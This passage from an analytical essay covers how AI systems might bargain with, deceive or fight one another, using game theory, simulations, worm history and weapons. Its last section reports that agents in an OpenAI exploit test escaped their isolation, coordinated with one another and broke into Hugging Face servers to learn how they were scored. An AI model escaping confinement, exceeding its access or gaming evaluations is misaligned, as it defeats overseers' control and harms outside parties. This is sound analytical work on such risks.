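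The claim about a single rogue is also too strong. Suppose peace gives A a share of 0.625, and A's chance of winning a war is 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does. After subtracting 0.1 for losses from the war, striking first is worth 0.6 to A and being attacked is worth 0.4. A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 11% likely to attack. If the chances of winning are 0.65 and 0.55 instead, the threshold rises to 43%. With one rogue in a hundred, A should wait in both cases.

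But an 11% threshold is not very reassuring. B might attack because it fears A, and A might fear B for that reason, so each side's suspicion could increase the other's. The economist Thomas Schelling thought that such a spiral could lead to war, but Powell has argued that it would not happen between fully rational opponents. Peaceful AIs could also join forces against the rogue, which would be better than attacking one another. The essay compares AGIs to countries that acquired nuclear weapons because others had them, but that was an arms race, and those countries have not fought a nuclear war with each other.

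An attacker also has to consider AIs it hasn't noticed. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) analyses an agent that wants to survive as long as possible and has found another agent nearby. It can attack, cooperate or do neither, but it can never be sure that no other agent is watching. An unseen agent might punish an attacker, help a peaceful agent, or destroy the neighbour whatever the first agent does.

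In Dam's main example, the neighbour is certain to attack, and each of its attacks has a 99% chance of succeeding. If nobody else gets involved, the agent can expect to survive for 2.63 of three steps if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing. Striking remains the better choice, whatever else the agent believes, as long as it thinks the probability that an unseen agent will act is at most 44.5%. Above that, the better choice depends on what the unseen agent would do. Over 201 steps, the threshold falls to 3.9% because others have more time to help or retaliate.

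These thresholds allow for the beliefs least favourable to striking, such as expecting an unseen agent to reward restraint and punish aggression. An agent could have good reasons to expect otherwise, and Dam does not conclude that it should hold back. The thresholds also don't apply to an agent that knows every alternative to striking would destroy it. The claim that AGIs must always strike first would hold only if every AGI knew this about its own situation.

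## How AI systems might keep the peace, and why that can fail

AIs could make and check deals in ways that governments cannot. An AI can show a rival its code, make copies of itself that negotiate in private, or help build a successor that serves both sides. The evidence that any of this would work comes from mathematical proofs and laboratory games.

### Programs that read each other

Suppose A and B each decide once, at the same moment, whether to sabotage the other's servers. If neither does, each gets 2. If both do, each gets 0. If only one does, the attacker gets 3 and the victim gets −1. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by attacking than by holding back, and the same is true for B. So both attack and get 0, although each would get 2 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they call holding back "cooperating" and attacking "defecting".

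Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having the players submit programs that act for them and can read each other's text. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player can do better by switching to a different program while the others keep theirs. Suppose A and B both submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

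The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 2. If A switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Neither side can gain by switching, even though there is no later round in which to retaliate. Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, in any game, programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others were trying to hurt it.

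The identity test is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program makes the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program behaves. Two AIs from different developers would never match. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues compare a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques" in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014).

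Their program FairBot replaces the comparison with a proof. It cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as those axioms prove only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this is less obvious because each needs a proof about the other first. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which was an obstacle when a parent AI tried to approve its successor. Let P be the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of P exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. This "if" statement is provable from the axioms, so by Löb's theorem P is provable too. Both programs find the proof and cooperate, even if they are written in different languages.

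FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could do better by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against programs that always cooperate, so it would attack an AI that never retaliated.

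Another approach is to simulate the opponent's program and see what it does. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. The program in Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids this by cooperating with a small probability without running a simulation, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying what the opponent does against it. If the probability is 5%, a chain of simulations between two such programs ends after 20 steps on average, always in cooperation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such programs treat two opponents alike if they behave alike, even if their code differs.

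### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

All these results assume that each side sees the program the other will actually run. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that if both players can change what they do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes (with each side using a single program) are those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that both defect. An AI that displays peaceful code while running something else is making this kind of hidden change.

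Testing a rival from the outside has the same weakness. An AI can behave well on every test and differently elsewhere, so tests deter it only if it can't tell them from real situations.

Partial information can be enough, though. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program that received imperfect signals about whom they faced. In one set of runs, a program cooperated only if it was at least 80% sure that its opponent was of a kind it would cooperate with. When the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, everyone ended up defecting. At 48%, every simulated population reached full cooperation. Programs that insisted on certainty needed complete transparency. (The paper treats this cooperation as a danger, because AIs that are supposed to check each other on people's behalf could collude in the same way.)

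Cryptography could help show which code is running. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a protocol in which someone commits cryptographically to a secret set of rules and later proves that a result followed from them, without revealing the rules. A similar proof might show that an AI's decision came from particular weights. But it would cover only that decision, and would not rule out the AI having a second system elsewhere with other instructions.

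A rival may not learn much even from genuine weights. FairBot needs a proof about its opponent, and nobody can prove how a network with billions of weights will behave in every situation. Even for toy programs, running the proof searches would take far too much computing, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what their programs would do by reasoning about them.

### Language models as readers of strategy

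A language model can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without proving anything about it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs for playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas and asked whether each would cooperate ten times in a row with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was replaced with random characters, so it was mostly following the code's logic. Still, an AI that misread one rival in eight could not safely disarm based on its reading of a rival's code, and a rival that wanted to mislead it would presumably be harder to read than these programs.

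The same researchers had agents write programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and let the agents rewrite them after each round. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round. After that, the agents relied mainly on how their opponents had behaved. Agents told to deceive wrote decoy code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a war that one surprise attack could decide, AI systems would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

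*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three ignored their opponents' code and played randomly. Glass's own tournament used strategies written in plain English. One player at a time decided whether to share a sum of money or keep it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what each strategy implied. Of nine strategies, "share with those who would share with me" came first, always sharing came eighth and always keeping the money came last. Plain English makes it easier to recognise a cooperative strategy that is worded differently, but it can also be misread. Claude also applied every strategy as written, whereas an AI outside the tournament could publish one strategy and follow another.

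AIs may also cooperate because they expect to think alike. If A believes that B will make the same choice as A, then A expects both to get 2 if it cooperates and both to get 0 if it defects. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their opponent was, from 0% to 100%, before they played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise, so a rival might be able to get them to cooperate by making up a score.

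*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, and found that outside enforcement was better than most alternatives at getting them to cooperate. Without any of these measures, the models achieved 7% of the possible gain from cooperation. Knowing the other player's past behaviour towards others raised this to between 23% and 32%, and playing the same opponent repeatedly raised it to 59%. A mediator that could act for both players raised it to 70%, and contracts with automatic payments raised it to 80%. However, the experimenters guaranteed that the mediator and the contracts would work as promised, and AIs close to war would need someone else to provide that guarantee.

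### Sharing secrets on conditions

In the earlier example, B did not know whether A was strong or weak, and its low offer led to war half the time. If A could prove its strength at no risk, the problem would disappear, because A would show the proof whenever it was strong, and B would take silence as a sign of weakness. But A can't safely prove its strength if its advantage is a flaw in B's servers that B doesn't know about.

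*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies agents that reveal a secret only to someone who has already made a binding promise about what they will do next. Suppose B commits to give A 0.75 if A proves that it is strong and 0.35 otherwise, and not to use anything else it learns. Without the deal, A could expect 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, so it gains 0.05 either way. B's average rises from 0.4 to 0.45, and both sides gain because they avoid wars they would otherwise have fought.

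The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such commitments make it possible to reach outcomes in which nothing is wasted, without a mediator. It also shows how to write the commitments as programs. Clifton concludes that if two AIs can make such commitments and verify such disclosures, an efficient arrangement is always available, so a failure to disclose must mean that they lack one of these abilities.

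They could easily lack both. B must promise to leave a flaw alone before it knows what the flaw is, and A would have trouble telling whether B was quietly repairing it. Clifton suggests that each AI could send a copy of itself to inspect the other, and that the copies could report back only what the bargain requires. Here they might report only "0.75". The two sides could then delete the copies, so that B never learned about the flaw. But whoever controls the computers the copies run on could read the copies' memory or secretly keep a copy. Even if an arrangement is available, it helps only if both AIs choose it.

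### Building a joint successor

Two AIs, A and B, could also stop being rivals by building a successor that pursues both their goals and giving it everything they own. Clifton calls this a "value handshake". The simplest version gives A's goal a weight w and B's goal a weight 1 − w, and the successor maximises the weighted total. Suppose A and B are fighting over three assets and score them as follows:

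| Asset | Value for A's goal | Value for B's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farm | 55 | 20 |
| Chip factory | 30 | 30 |
| Laboratory | 15 | 50 |

With w at 0.6, the solar farm counts for 0.6 × 55 = 33 if the successor uses it for A's goal and 0.4 × 20 = 8 if it uses it for B's. A's goal also gets the chip factory, by 18 to 12, and B's goal gets the laboratory, by 20 to 9. A's goal gets 85 in total and B's gets 50. If they fought instead, A would have a 60% chance of taking everything, and A would lose 10 and B 15 in the fighting. A could then expect 50 and B 25. Merging is much better for both, partly because each asset is used for the goal where it counts most.

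A goal's weight can differ from its share of the assets. When w is 0.8, A's goal gets all three assets and B would rather fight. In this example, both prefer merging to war if w is between about 0.27 and 0.77.

A can also cheat by misstating its goal. If w is 0.6 and A claims to value the assets at 30, 30 and 40, the successor gives everything to A's goal. B would have to check A's actual goal, but nobody can currently read an AI's goal from its weights.

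B also has to check how the successor is built. Whoever runs the training could add a hidden instruction, and B might not find it by examining the training data, since models can sometimes pass on traits through data that looks harmless. To reduce the risk, A and B could start from a model that neither made, train it on computers that both can monitor, and require both to approve every change. They could then transfer their assets a few at a time while testing the successor. But each transfer gives the successor more power, and a side that secretly keeps a copy of itself and some chips could attack later.

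### Threats against harmless targets

Suppose B threatens to destroy A's research records unless A hands over some chips. A might think B is bluffing and refuse, and B might then carry out the threat. A surrogate goal would make this less harmful. A's designers, or A itself, would give A a goal that doesn't otherwise matter, such as preventing B from simulating clouds (Clifton's example), and make A respond to threats against that goal exactly as it responds to threats against its records. A would then give up just as many chips to stop B from simulating clouds, so B could threaten to do that instead. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, B simulates clouds and the records survive.

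B needs a reason to switch targets. Simulating clouds might take fewer resources or be less likely to provoke retaliation, but if it takes too few, other AIs may start making threats too. B also has to believe that A really cares whether clouds are simulated. If B suspects a trick, it will keep threatening the records.

Surrogate goals are closely related to safe Pareto improvements, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and neither worse off. It is safe if the owners can be sure of this without predicting how the AIs representing them will bargain. Suppose two owners each send an AI to bargain over a data centre, and each AI can demand it or yield. The owners agree that if both AIs demand it, each side will suspend its work for a day instead of going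 to war. They also instruct the AIs to bargain exactly as if two demands still meant war.

| What the AIs do | Payoffs with war (A, B) | Payoffs with the substitute (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| A demands, B yields | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A yields, B demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both demand | −5, −5 | −1, −1 |

The AIs make the same choices as before, and both owners do at least as well in every row. Suppose each AI demands the data centre one time in six. Given the payoffs with war, neither can do better by changing how often it does so. They clash once in 36 encounters, and each owner gets an average of 0.83 with war and 0.94 with the substitute.

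The instruction to bargain as if war were still possible is crucial. If the AIs acted on the real loss from a clash, which is only 1, each would demand half the time at the resulting balance. They would clash in a quarter of encounters, and the average would fall to 0.5, which is worse than when clashes meant war. Either owner also has a reason to cheat. If A's AI demands one time in six and B's secretly acts on the real loss of 1, B's does best by always demanding, which gives B 1.5 on average and A slightly less than zero.

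Each side therefore has to verify how the other's AI makes decisions, and Clifton notes that Oesterheld and Conitzer's version of safe Pareto improvements relies on strong abilities to commit and disclose. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies a version based on commitments that others can verify afterwards. Checking afterwards could be enough if the victim of a broken promise can still respond, but not if breaking the promise wins the war.

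### Racing to commit first

Being able to make binding promises would solve many of these problems, but it could also start a war. In the game with war, suppose A irrevocably commits to demanding the data centre and B finds out before choosing. B gets 0 if it yields and −5 if it demands, so it yields and A gets 2. B could have done the same to A, so each has a reason to commit first. If both commit before either learns of the other's commitment, they go to war.

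Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019). Suppose A thinks that B has already committed with probability r, and that if A waits, B will certainly commit first and leave A with 0. Committing now is worth

2(1 − r) − 5r = 2 − 7r

to A, which is more than 0 if r is below about 29%. If both AIs put the probability at 20%, both commit and they go to war. Kokotajlo's most worrying point is that an AI may want to commit before it has thought carefully or learned much about its rivals. Once it knows that B has committed, yielding is the sensible choice, so it may prefer not to find out.

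One reply is that committing first helps A only if the other side gives in. If B is known to ignore commitments that rivals make to exploit it, A gains nothing by committing first. But B's policy is also a commitment, and it prevents war only if A learns of it before A commits. The two may also disagree about what counts as exploitation, since each could sincerely regard its own demand as fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to handle disagreements about what is fair, which Clifton lists among the possible remedies. Suppose A thinks an equal split is fair, B demands 60%, and both get nothing if A refuses. If A always accepted, B would have a reason to demand more. A could instead accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. B would then get just under 50% on average, and so gain nothing by demanding more than half. They would still reach a deal about five times in six, but they would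 sometimes fight over an honest difference of opinion.

Clifton also suggests that people could write guidance on which kinds of reasoning about commitments to encourage or discourage in an AI, so that it doesn't lock in a disastrous demand early on. This would be easiest to do now, because a commitment wins concessions only if rivals can see it and believe it is permanent. Today's AIs can hardly make such commitments, since their developers can retrain them or change their instructions at any time. The danger would grow as AIs became better at making them.

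## How a war between AI systems would be fought

No AI systems have yet fought a war with each other. But for more than forty years people have written programs that destroy or remove other programs, first in a game and then on real computers.

### Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, two or more programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The memory is a ring of cells, typically 8,000, each holding one instruction, and the simulator runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. A warrior can write to any cell, including those that hold its opponent's code, and the last warrior running wins. The basic weapon is an instruction called DAT, which kills any process that tries to run it. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some search for the opponent's code before attacking it.

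In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to breed warriors. The model rewrote existing programs, the simulator tested the new versions, and the best ones became the starting point for more changes. In the first experiment, the researchers bred a specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors. Of these 294, 89% lost to at least one specialist. But a single specialist beat or tied only 28% of the human-written warriors on average, because it had adapted to one opponent.

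They then bred warriors in sequence. The second had to beat the first, the third had to do well against the first two, and so on. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and tested the results against human warriors not used in training. Later warriors beat or tied more of these opponents. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code did not become more similar. This trend was weak and showed up only across many runs.

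The most successful warriors ran many processes at once, and an opponent has to stop every one of them to win. Warriors with only a few processes did better if they used a large part of the memory.

Core War leaves no room for a deal, because the surviving warriors divide a fixed number of points at each step. If two warriors both last to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, it gets 1.5 and the other gets 0.5. The results are therefore evidence about how programs might fight, but not about whether AIs that could bargain would do so. However, one finding is relevant to bargaining. A simple statistical model given only a warrior's code accounted for about 46% of the variation in how well warriors did. If code gives only a rough idea of strength even in a game this small, two AIs could easily disagree about who would win a real war.

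### Worms that evicted other worms

In August 2003 the Blaster worm infected more than 100,000 Windows computers in a week. A second worm, Welchia, soon entered through the same flaw, removed Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's fix. *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster* (Bekker, 2003) called Welchia an apparently misguided attempt to do good. Welchia could bring down a company's network when too many computers downloaded the fix at once, according to Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms*. It also failed to get rid of Blaster, and a year later researchers still found infected machines on roughly 90,000 local networks.

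In early 2004, new versions of the Netsky worm removed two rival worms, Bagle and MyDoom. MyDoom's makers responded with a version that Netsky could not disable, and Bagle's makers insulted Netsky's author in their code, according to The Register's *War of the worms turns into war of words* (2004). Steven Sundermeier of the antivirus company Central Command warned that the feud might be a cover for something else.

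The Mirai botnet of 2016 shut down competing infections on the devices it entered, including other versions of Mirai. It also closed the remote-login services that a rival could have used to get in. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) found that Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and 600,000 at its peak. After Mirai's source code became public, dozens of variants appeared, and their operators competed for the same devices. Restarting a device erased the infection but usually left the device open to another, so a rival that had been evicted could return.

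Such evictions still happen. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes a worm, discovered in April 2026, that begins by removing the tools of a criminal group called TeamPCP and reports to its operator whether this worked. The worm also steals passwords, so its author now seems more likely to be a former member of TeamPCP than a security researcher cleaning up infections, the possibility SentinelLABS first considered. A month earlier, TeamPCP had tried to involve itself in a human war. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that TeamPCP's own worm wiped data on machines that used Iran's time zone or had Farsi as their default language.

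People wrote all these worms and chose their targets, so the fights were between human groups. When Netsky's makers programmed it to remove MyDoom, MyDoom's makers had to write a new version. A worm that ran its own AI model, like the experimental one by Guan and colleagues, might be able to make such changes itself.

### Automated hacking contests

In August 2016 the American defence research agency DARPA held the first all-machine hacking tournament. Seven systems competed for more than eight hours. Each had to find and fix flaws in software that nobody had analysed before, and find its opponents' weaknesses before they did (DARPA, 2016). The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million, even though it crashed more than halfway through, according to Dark Reading. In a test based on famous old attacks, six of the seven systems fixed the flaw exploited by the SQL Slammer worm.

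Mayhem then entered a contest against human experts. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, said beforehand that anything better than last place would be shocking. Three years later, Garfinkel and Dafoe noted in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that people still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed.

Mayhem and its rivals were specialised systems, but general-purpose language models can now do some of the same work, as in the replication tests by Air and colleagues. The targets in those tests did not fight back, so the tests show less about a war between AIs than DARPA's contest did.

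### Computers, electricity and chips

In a larger war, the two sides would use computers to fight, and computers would also be much of what they were fighting over. Each side would gain more by capturing the other's computers than by destroying them. Suppose A has 60,000 AI chips and B has 40,000. If A destroys 10,000 of B's chips, A's share of the total rises from 60% to 67%. If A captures them instead, its share rises to 70%, and it has 10,000 more chips to use after the war. B would therefore have a reason to destroy chips it was about to lose.

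Cutting off electricity stops a data centre once its generators run out of fuel, but the AI's weights stay on the disks, so it can start again when the power comes back. An attack on the power supply can therefore give the attacker a temporary advantage but can't eliminate a rival. It may also hurt the attacker, since two AIs that rent computers from the same company could be running in the same building.

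Chip factories would matter only in a long war. Bombing one would make no difference in the first week, and an AI that lost 5% of its computers every month and couldn't replace them would still have about half of them after a year. By then the supply of new chips would be crucial. A few factories make nearly all the most advanced chips, so both sides might depend on the same ones and want to keep them working.

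People currently run the power stations, chip factories and data centres. Until robots could do this work, each AI would have to get people to do it by persuading, paying or deceiving them.

### Impersonation and captured copies

Copies that work together over a network need to verify which messages come from their own side. Digital signatures help, because producing one requires the right secret key. But a copy that signs messages needs access to a key, so a rival that captures the copy may get the key too.

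A captured copy would be far more useful than a human prisoner. Whoever controls the computer can read the copy's memory, change its instructions and make it work against its former side. They can also restart it from the same saved state thousands of times to see how it responds to different offers and threats, and it will not remember the earlier attempts. Because the other copies have the same weights, its answers would help predict their behavior. This might shorten a war that started because neither side knew how much the other would accept, but it might also show the captor how to win.

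Identical copies share the same weaknesses. Suppose B has a message with a 1% chance of persuading a copy of A to change sides. If A has 1,000 copies that all differ, and the chances are independent, B can expect to turn about ten. If the copies are identical and always respond in the same way, B has a 1% chance of turning all 1,000 and otherwise turns none. A could reduce this risk by using several different models, but they might come to disagree with each other.

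A third AI could also attack A and make B look responsible. Experts were unsure whether the Netsky feud was real, and SentinelLABS could only suggest who had made PCPJack. An AI that had to respond within seconds would have even less evidence.

### Drones and other physical force

An AI can't hack into a disk that isn't connected to anything. To destroy a copy stored there, it would need physical force or a person willing to help.

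Autonomous weapons choose their own targets. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on them, described their development in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Since at least the 1980s, warships have had an automatic mode that shoots down incoming missiles when people would be too slow. Armed forces have rarely used such modes in combat. In 2003, the Patriot, an American air-defence system, was involved in friendly-fire incidents. Ukraine's front lines have tens of thousands of drones, but people control most of them remotely, and they don't work together as a group.

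Scharre expects that to change over the next few decades. Armies have platoons and companies because no commander can give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. A swarm of 10,000 drones could coordinate directly, attack from many directions at once and adapt as the enemy moved. If copies of one AI model controlled the drones, each might also be good at predicting what the others would do.

Human armed forces own these weapons today. Two AIs could fight each other with them only if each took control of some or persuaded people to hand them over.

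### Why defeat would be hard to define

Killing an AI's instances would achieve little unless the attacker also took or destroyed the computers they run on. Training a soldier takes months, but starting another instance of an AI can take seconds if there is a chip to run it on. An AI that loses 1,000 instances but keeps all its chips can be back at full strength within minutes, except for any memories it had not saved. If it loses its chips, it can't do anything, even if it still has all its files.

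Even an overwhelming victory might not last. An attacker might remove all but one of 10,000 copies. If the number of copies can double every 1.7 days, as in the earlier example where defenders took ten days to find each copy, the survivor can rebuild the population in about 23 days. It would need computers to run on, so the attacker would have to guard the captured machines and keep searching for surviving copies. The Blaster worm lasted for more than a year mainly because people neglected their computers, and an AI that was trying to hide could be harder to eliminate.

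If an AI's active copies surrendered, an offline backup would not receive the news and might start up months later with orders to fight. The losing side could not prove that it had no such backups, so a winner that insisted on destroying every copy might never be able to confirm that it had finished. It would do better to demand something it could check, such as control of the loser's largest data centres.

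### Backups that deter an attack

Backups could also prevent a war if the attacker expects the survivors to retaliate. Suppose peace gives A half of a prize worth 1. If A attacks and destroys all of B's backups, it gets the whole prize. If it misses even one, it gets nothing and loses 0.2 to retaliation. A has a 95% chance of finding each backup, independently of the others. If there are n backups, attacking is worth

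0.95ⁿ − 0.2(1 − 0.95ⁿ)

to A on average. This comes to 0.52 with ten backups and 0.48 with eleven, so the eleventh is enough to make peace the better choice. But if A can find a list of all the locations, the chances are no longer independent, and adding more backups to the list won't help.

Storing a backup preserves an AI, but to deter an attack, the AI also needs chips to run the backup on and a way to do damage. Nuclear powers have a similar problem. Scharre says that the United States and Russia have both built forces that should be able to survive a first strike and retaliate, but that a large strike could still put either at a severe disadvantage. Each therefore has a reason to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, with only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. An AI with safe backups but exposed data centres would also be tempted to attack while it still could.

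Hidden backups deter a rival only if the rival believes they exist. A system could reveal one as evidence, but this would expose that hiding place and would not prove that the system had others.

### Flash crashes and flash wars

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes. The trigger was a firm selling about $4 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index. Fast trading programs then began buying and reselling the same contracts to each other, according to a regulators' report quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In about 15 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. Trading then paused for five seconds, and prices stabilised when it resumed, according to Drum (2010). The regulators found no sign that anyone had manipulated the market.

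In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warned that autonomous weapons could cause a "flash war", similar to a flash crash in the stock market. Each side's machines would react to the other's, and the fighting could escalate before people understood what was happening. Stock markets now have circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too quickly, but wars have no equivalent.

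Speed alone doesn't cause escalation. If each side answers every attack with one that is 10% stronger, the attacks are about 300 times as strong after 60 exchanges, whether each exchange takes a second or an hour. If each answer is 10% weaker, the fighting dies down at either speed. But at one exchange a second, the 300-fold increase takes a minute, which gives people almost no chance to step in.

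Armed forces may feel they have to accept this risk. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster.

Scharre illustrates the value of human judgement with the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov knew that the warning system was new, and thought that a real attack would use far more missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction. Scharre thinks an automated system would have followed its programming. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model could also consider the context and the stakes. That seems right, but Petrov had time to check with the radar stations. An AI that had to respond within a second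 might reason just as well but be unable to check.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends that military AI have safeguards modelled on the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt all trading at once. An army that paused only its own systems, however, would be vulnerable until they restarted. Two AIs might agree to pause together, and if both ran on the same company's computers, the company could suspend them both.

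Much of a war would still be slow, because moving a large model to a new machine takes time, drones have to fly to their targets, and chip factories take years to build. A flash war could therefore be the start of a much longer one.

### Whether attack or defence is cheaper

The offence-defence balance compares the cost of a successful attack with the cost of defending against it. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. When attack is cheap, each side has more reason to fear the other, and perhaps to attack first. The advantage of striking first is separate from this balance, because even an expensive attack may work better as a surprise.

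Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the balance can shift from attack to defence as both sides invest more. In their model of hacking, B's software has N undiscovered flaws. A finds a of them at random and B finds d. B fixes the ones it finds, so the average number that A can use is

a(N − d)/N.

Suppose there are 100 flaws, each side finds them at random, and the attacker can use only those the defender misses. If each side finds 10, the attacker can use 9 on average. If each finds 50, it can use 25. If each finds 90, it can use 9 again, and if each finds all 100, it can use none. Extra effort by both sides helps the attacker until each has found half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

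Their model of a ground invasion works similarly. Suppose a border has ten crossings, each with room for 1,000 soldiers per side, and each defender can stop two attackers. The defending army doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads out evenly. If both armies have 1,000 soldiers, the attackers all go to one crossing, meet 100 defenders and get 800 soldiers through. If both have 3,000, the attackers fill three crossings, meet 300 defenders at each and get 1,200 soldiers through in total. If both have 5,000, every crossing has 500 defenders, who can stop the 1,000 attackers that fit there, so nobody gets through.

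This reversal happens only if the defender can eventually cover every point of attack, which may be impossible against missiles. If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile and 80% hit, two out of ten missiles get through, or 200 out of 1,000. Adding enough interceptors to close every gap might not work, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe are unsure whether this limit applies to drone swarms. Defensive drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the space around a target.

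The hacking model suggests that when AIs attack each other's software, better tools for finding flaws will eventually favour the defender. If the two AIs are similar, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would help the defender even more. But the model assumes that no new flaws appear, and AI systems now write a lot of new software, which can contain new flaws. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

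The model also assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. The Blaster worm appeared almost four weeks after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it used, but many people had not installed the fix. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that organisations have to invest in defence to get the benefit. An AI might fix its own computers within minutes and still lose its electricity because the power company took months to do the same.

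It isn't clear how close software is to the point where defence gains the advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says AI may shift the balance between attack and defence in unpredictable ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that looking for ways to shift the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side it favours now.

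Making attack easier doesn't always make countries worse off, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. When attackers have a large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be short and less damaging. A moderate advantage is worse, because countries have to spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that still happen are large. But this may not apply to AIs that can restore themselves from backups. If data centres were easy to attack but hidden copies usually survived, wars between AIs could be easy to start and still last a long time.

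## What AI agents have done so far when they cooperate or compete

Companies already run many AI agents side by side, and researchers have put agents into games and simulated crises to see how they treat one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides what can go wrong into three kinds. A failure to cooperate is miscoordination if the agents have the same goal and conflict if their goals differ. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, for example between sellers who should be competing, or between agents that all pursue something their developers never intended.

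Agents that each want to win the same prize count as having different goals, like the two copies that each wanted to make the most paper clips itself. Hammond and colleagues define conflict broadly, as any outcome that could have been better for one agent without being worse for another. This includes lawsuits and overfishing as well as wars, so much of the evidence on conflict between AI agents involves nothing like a war.

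### Drivers who learned different rules

Hammond and colleagues used a driving simulation to show how AI models can fail to coordinate. They trained one GPT-3.5 model to make way for emergency vehicles by moving right, as American drivers do, and another to move left, following an Indian convention. A third model described road scenes to both, and each decided what to do. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40.

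The researchers trained the models to behave in incompatible ways, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often real agents would get in each other's way. But the experiment shows that agents can share a goal and still fail if they have no chance to agree on a rule first. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and at predicting others. Conflict and collusion could get worse as agents become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own goals work against the outcome people want.

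### The OpenAI agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of these agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, mainly to try to learn how the test's scoring worked.

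The fullest account of how the agents behaved is Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a joint report with METR. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI going through the agents' messages and records of their reasoning.

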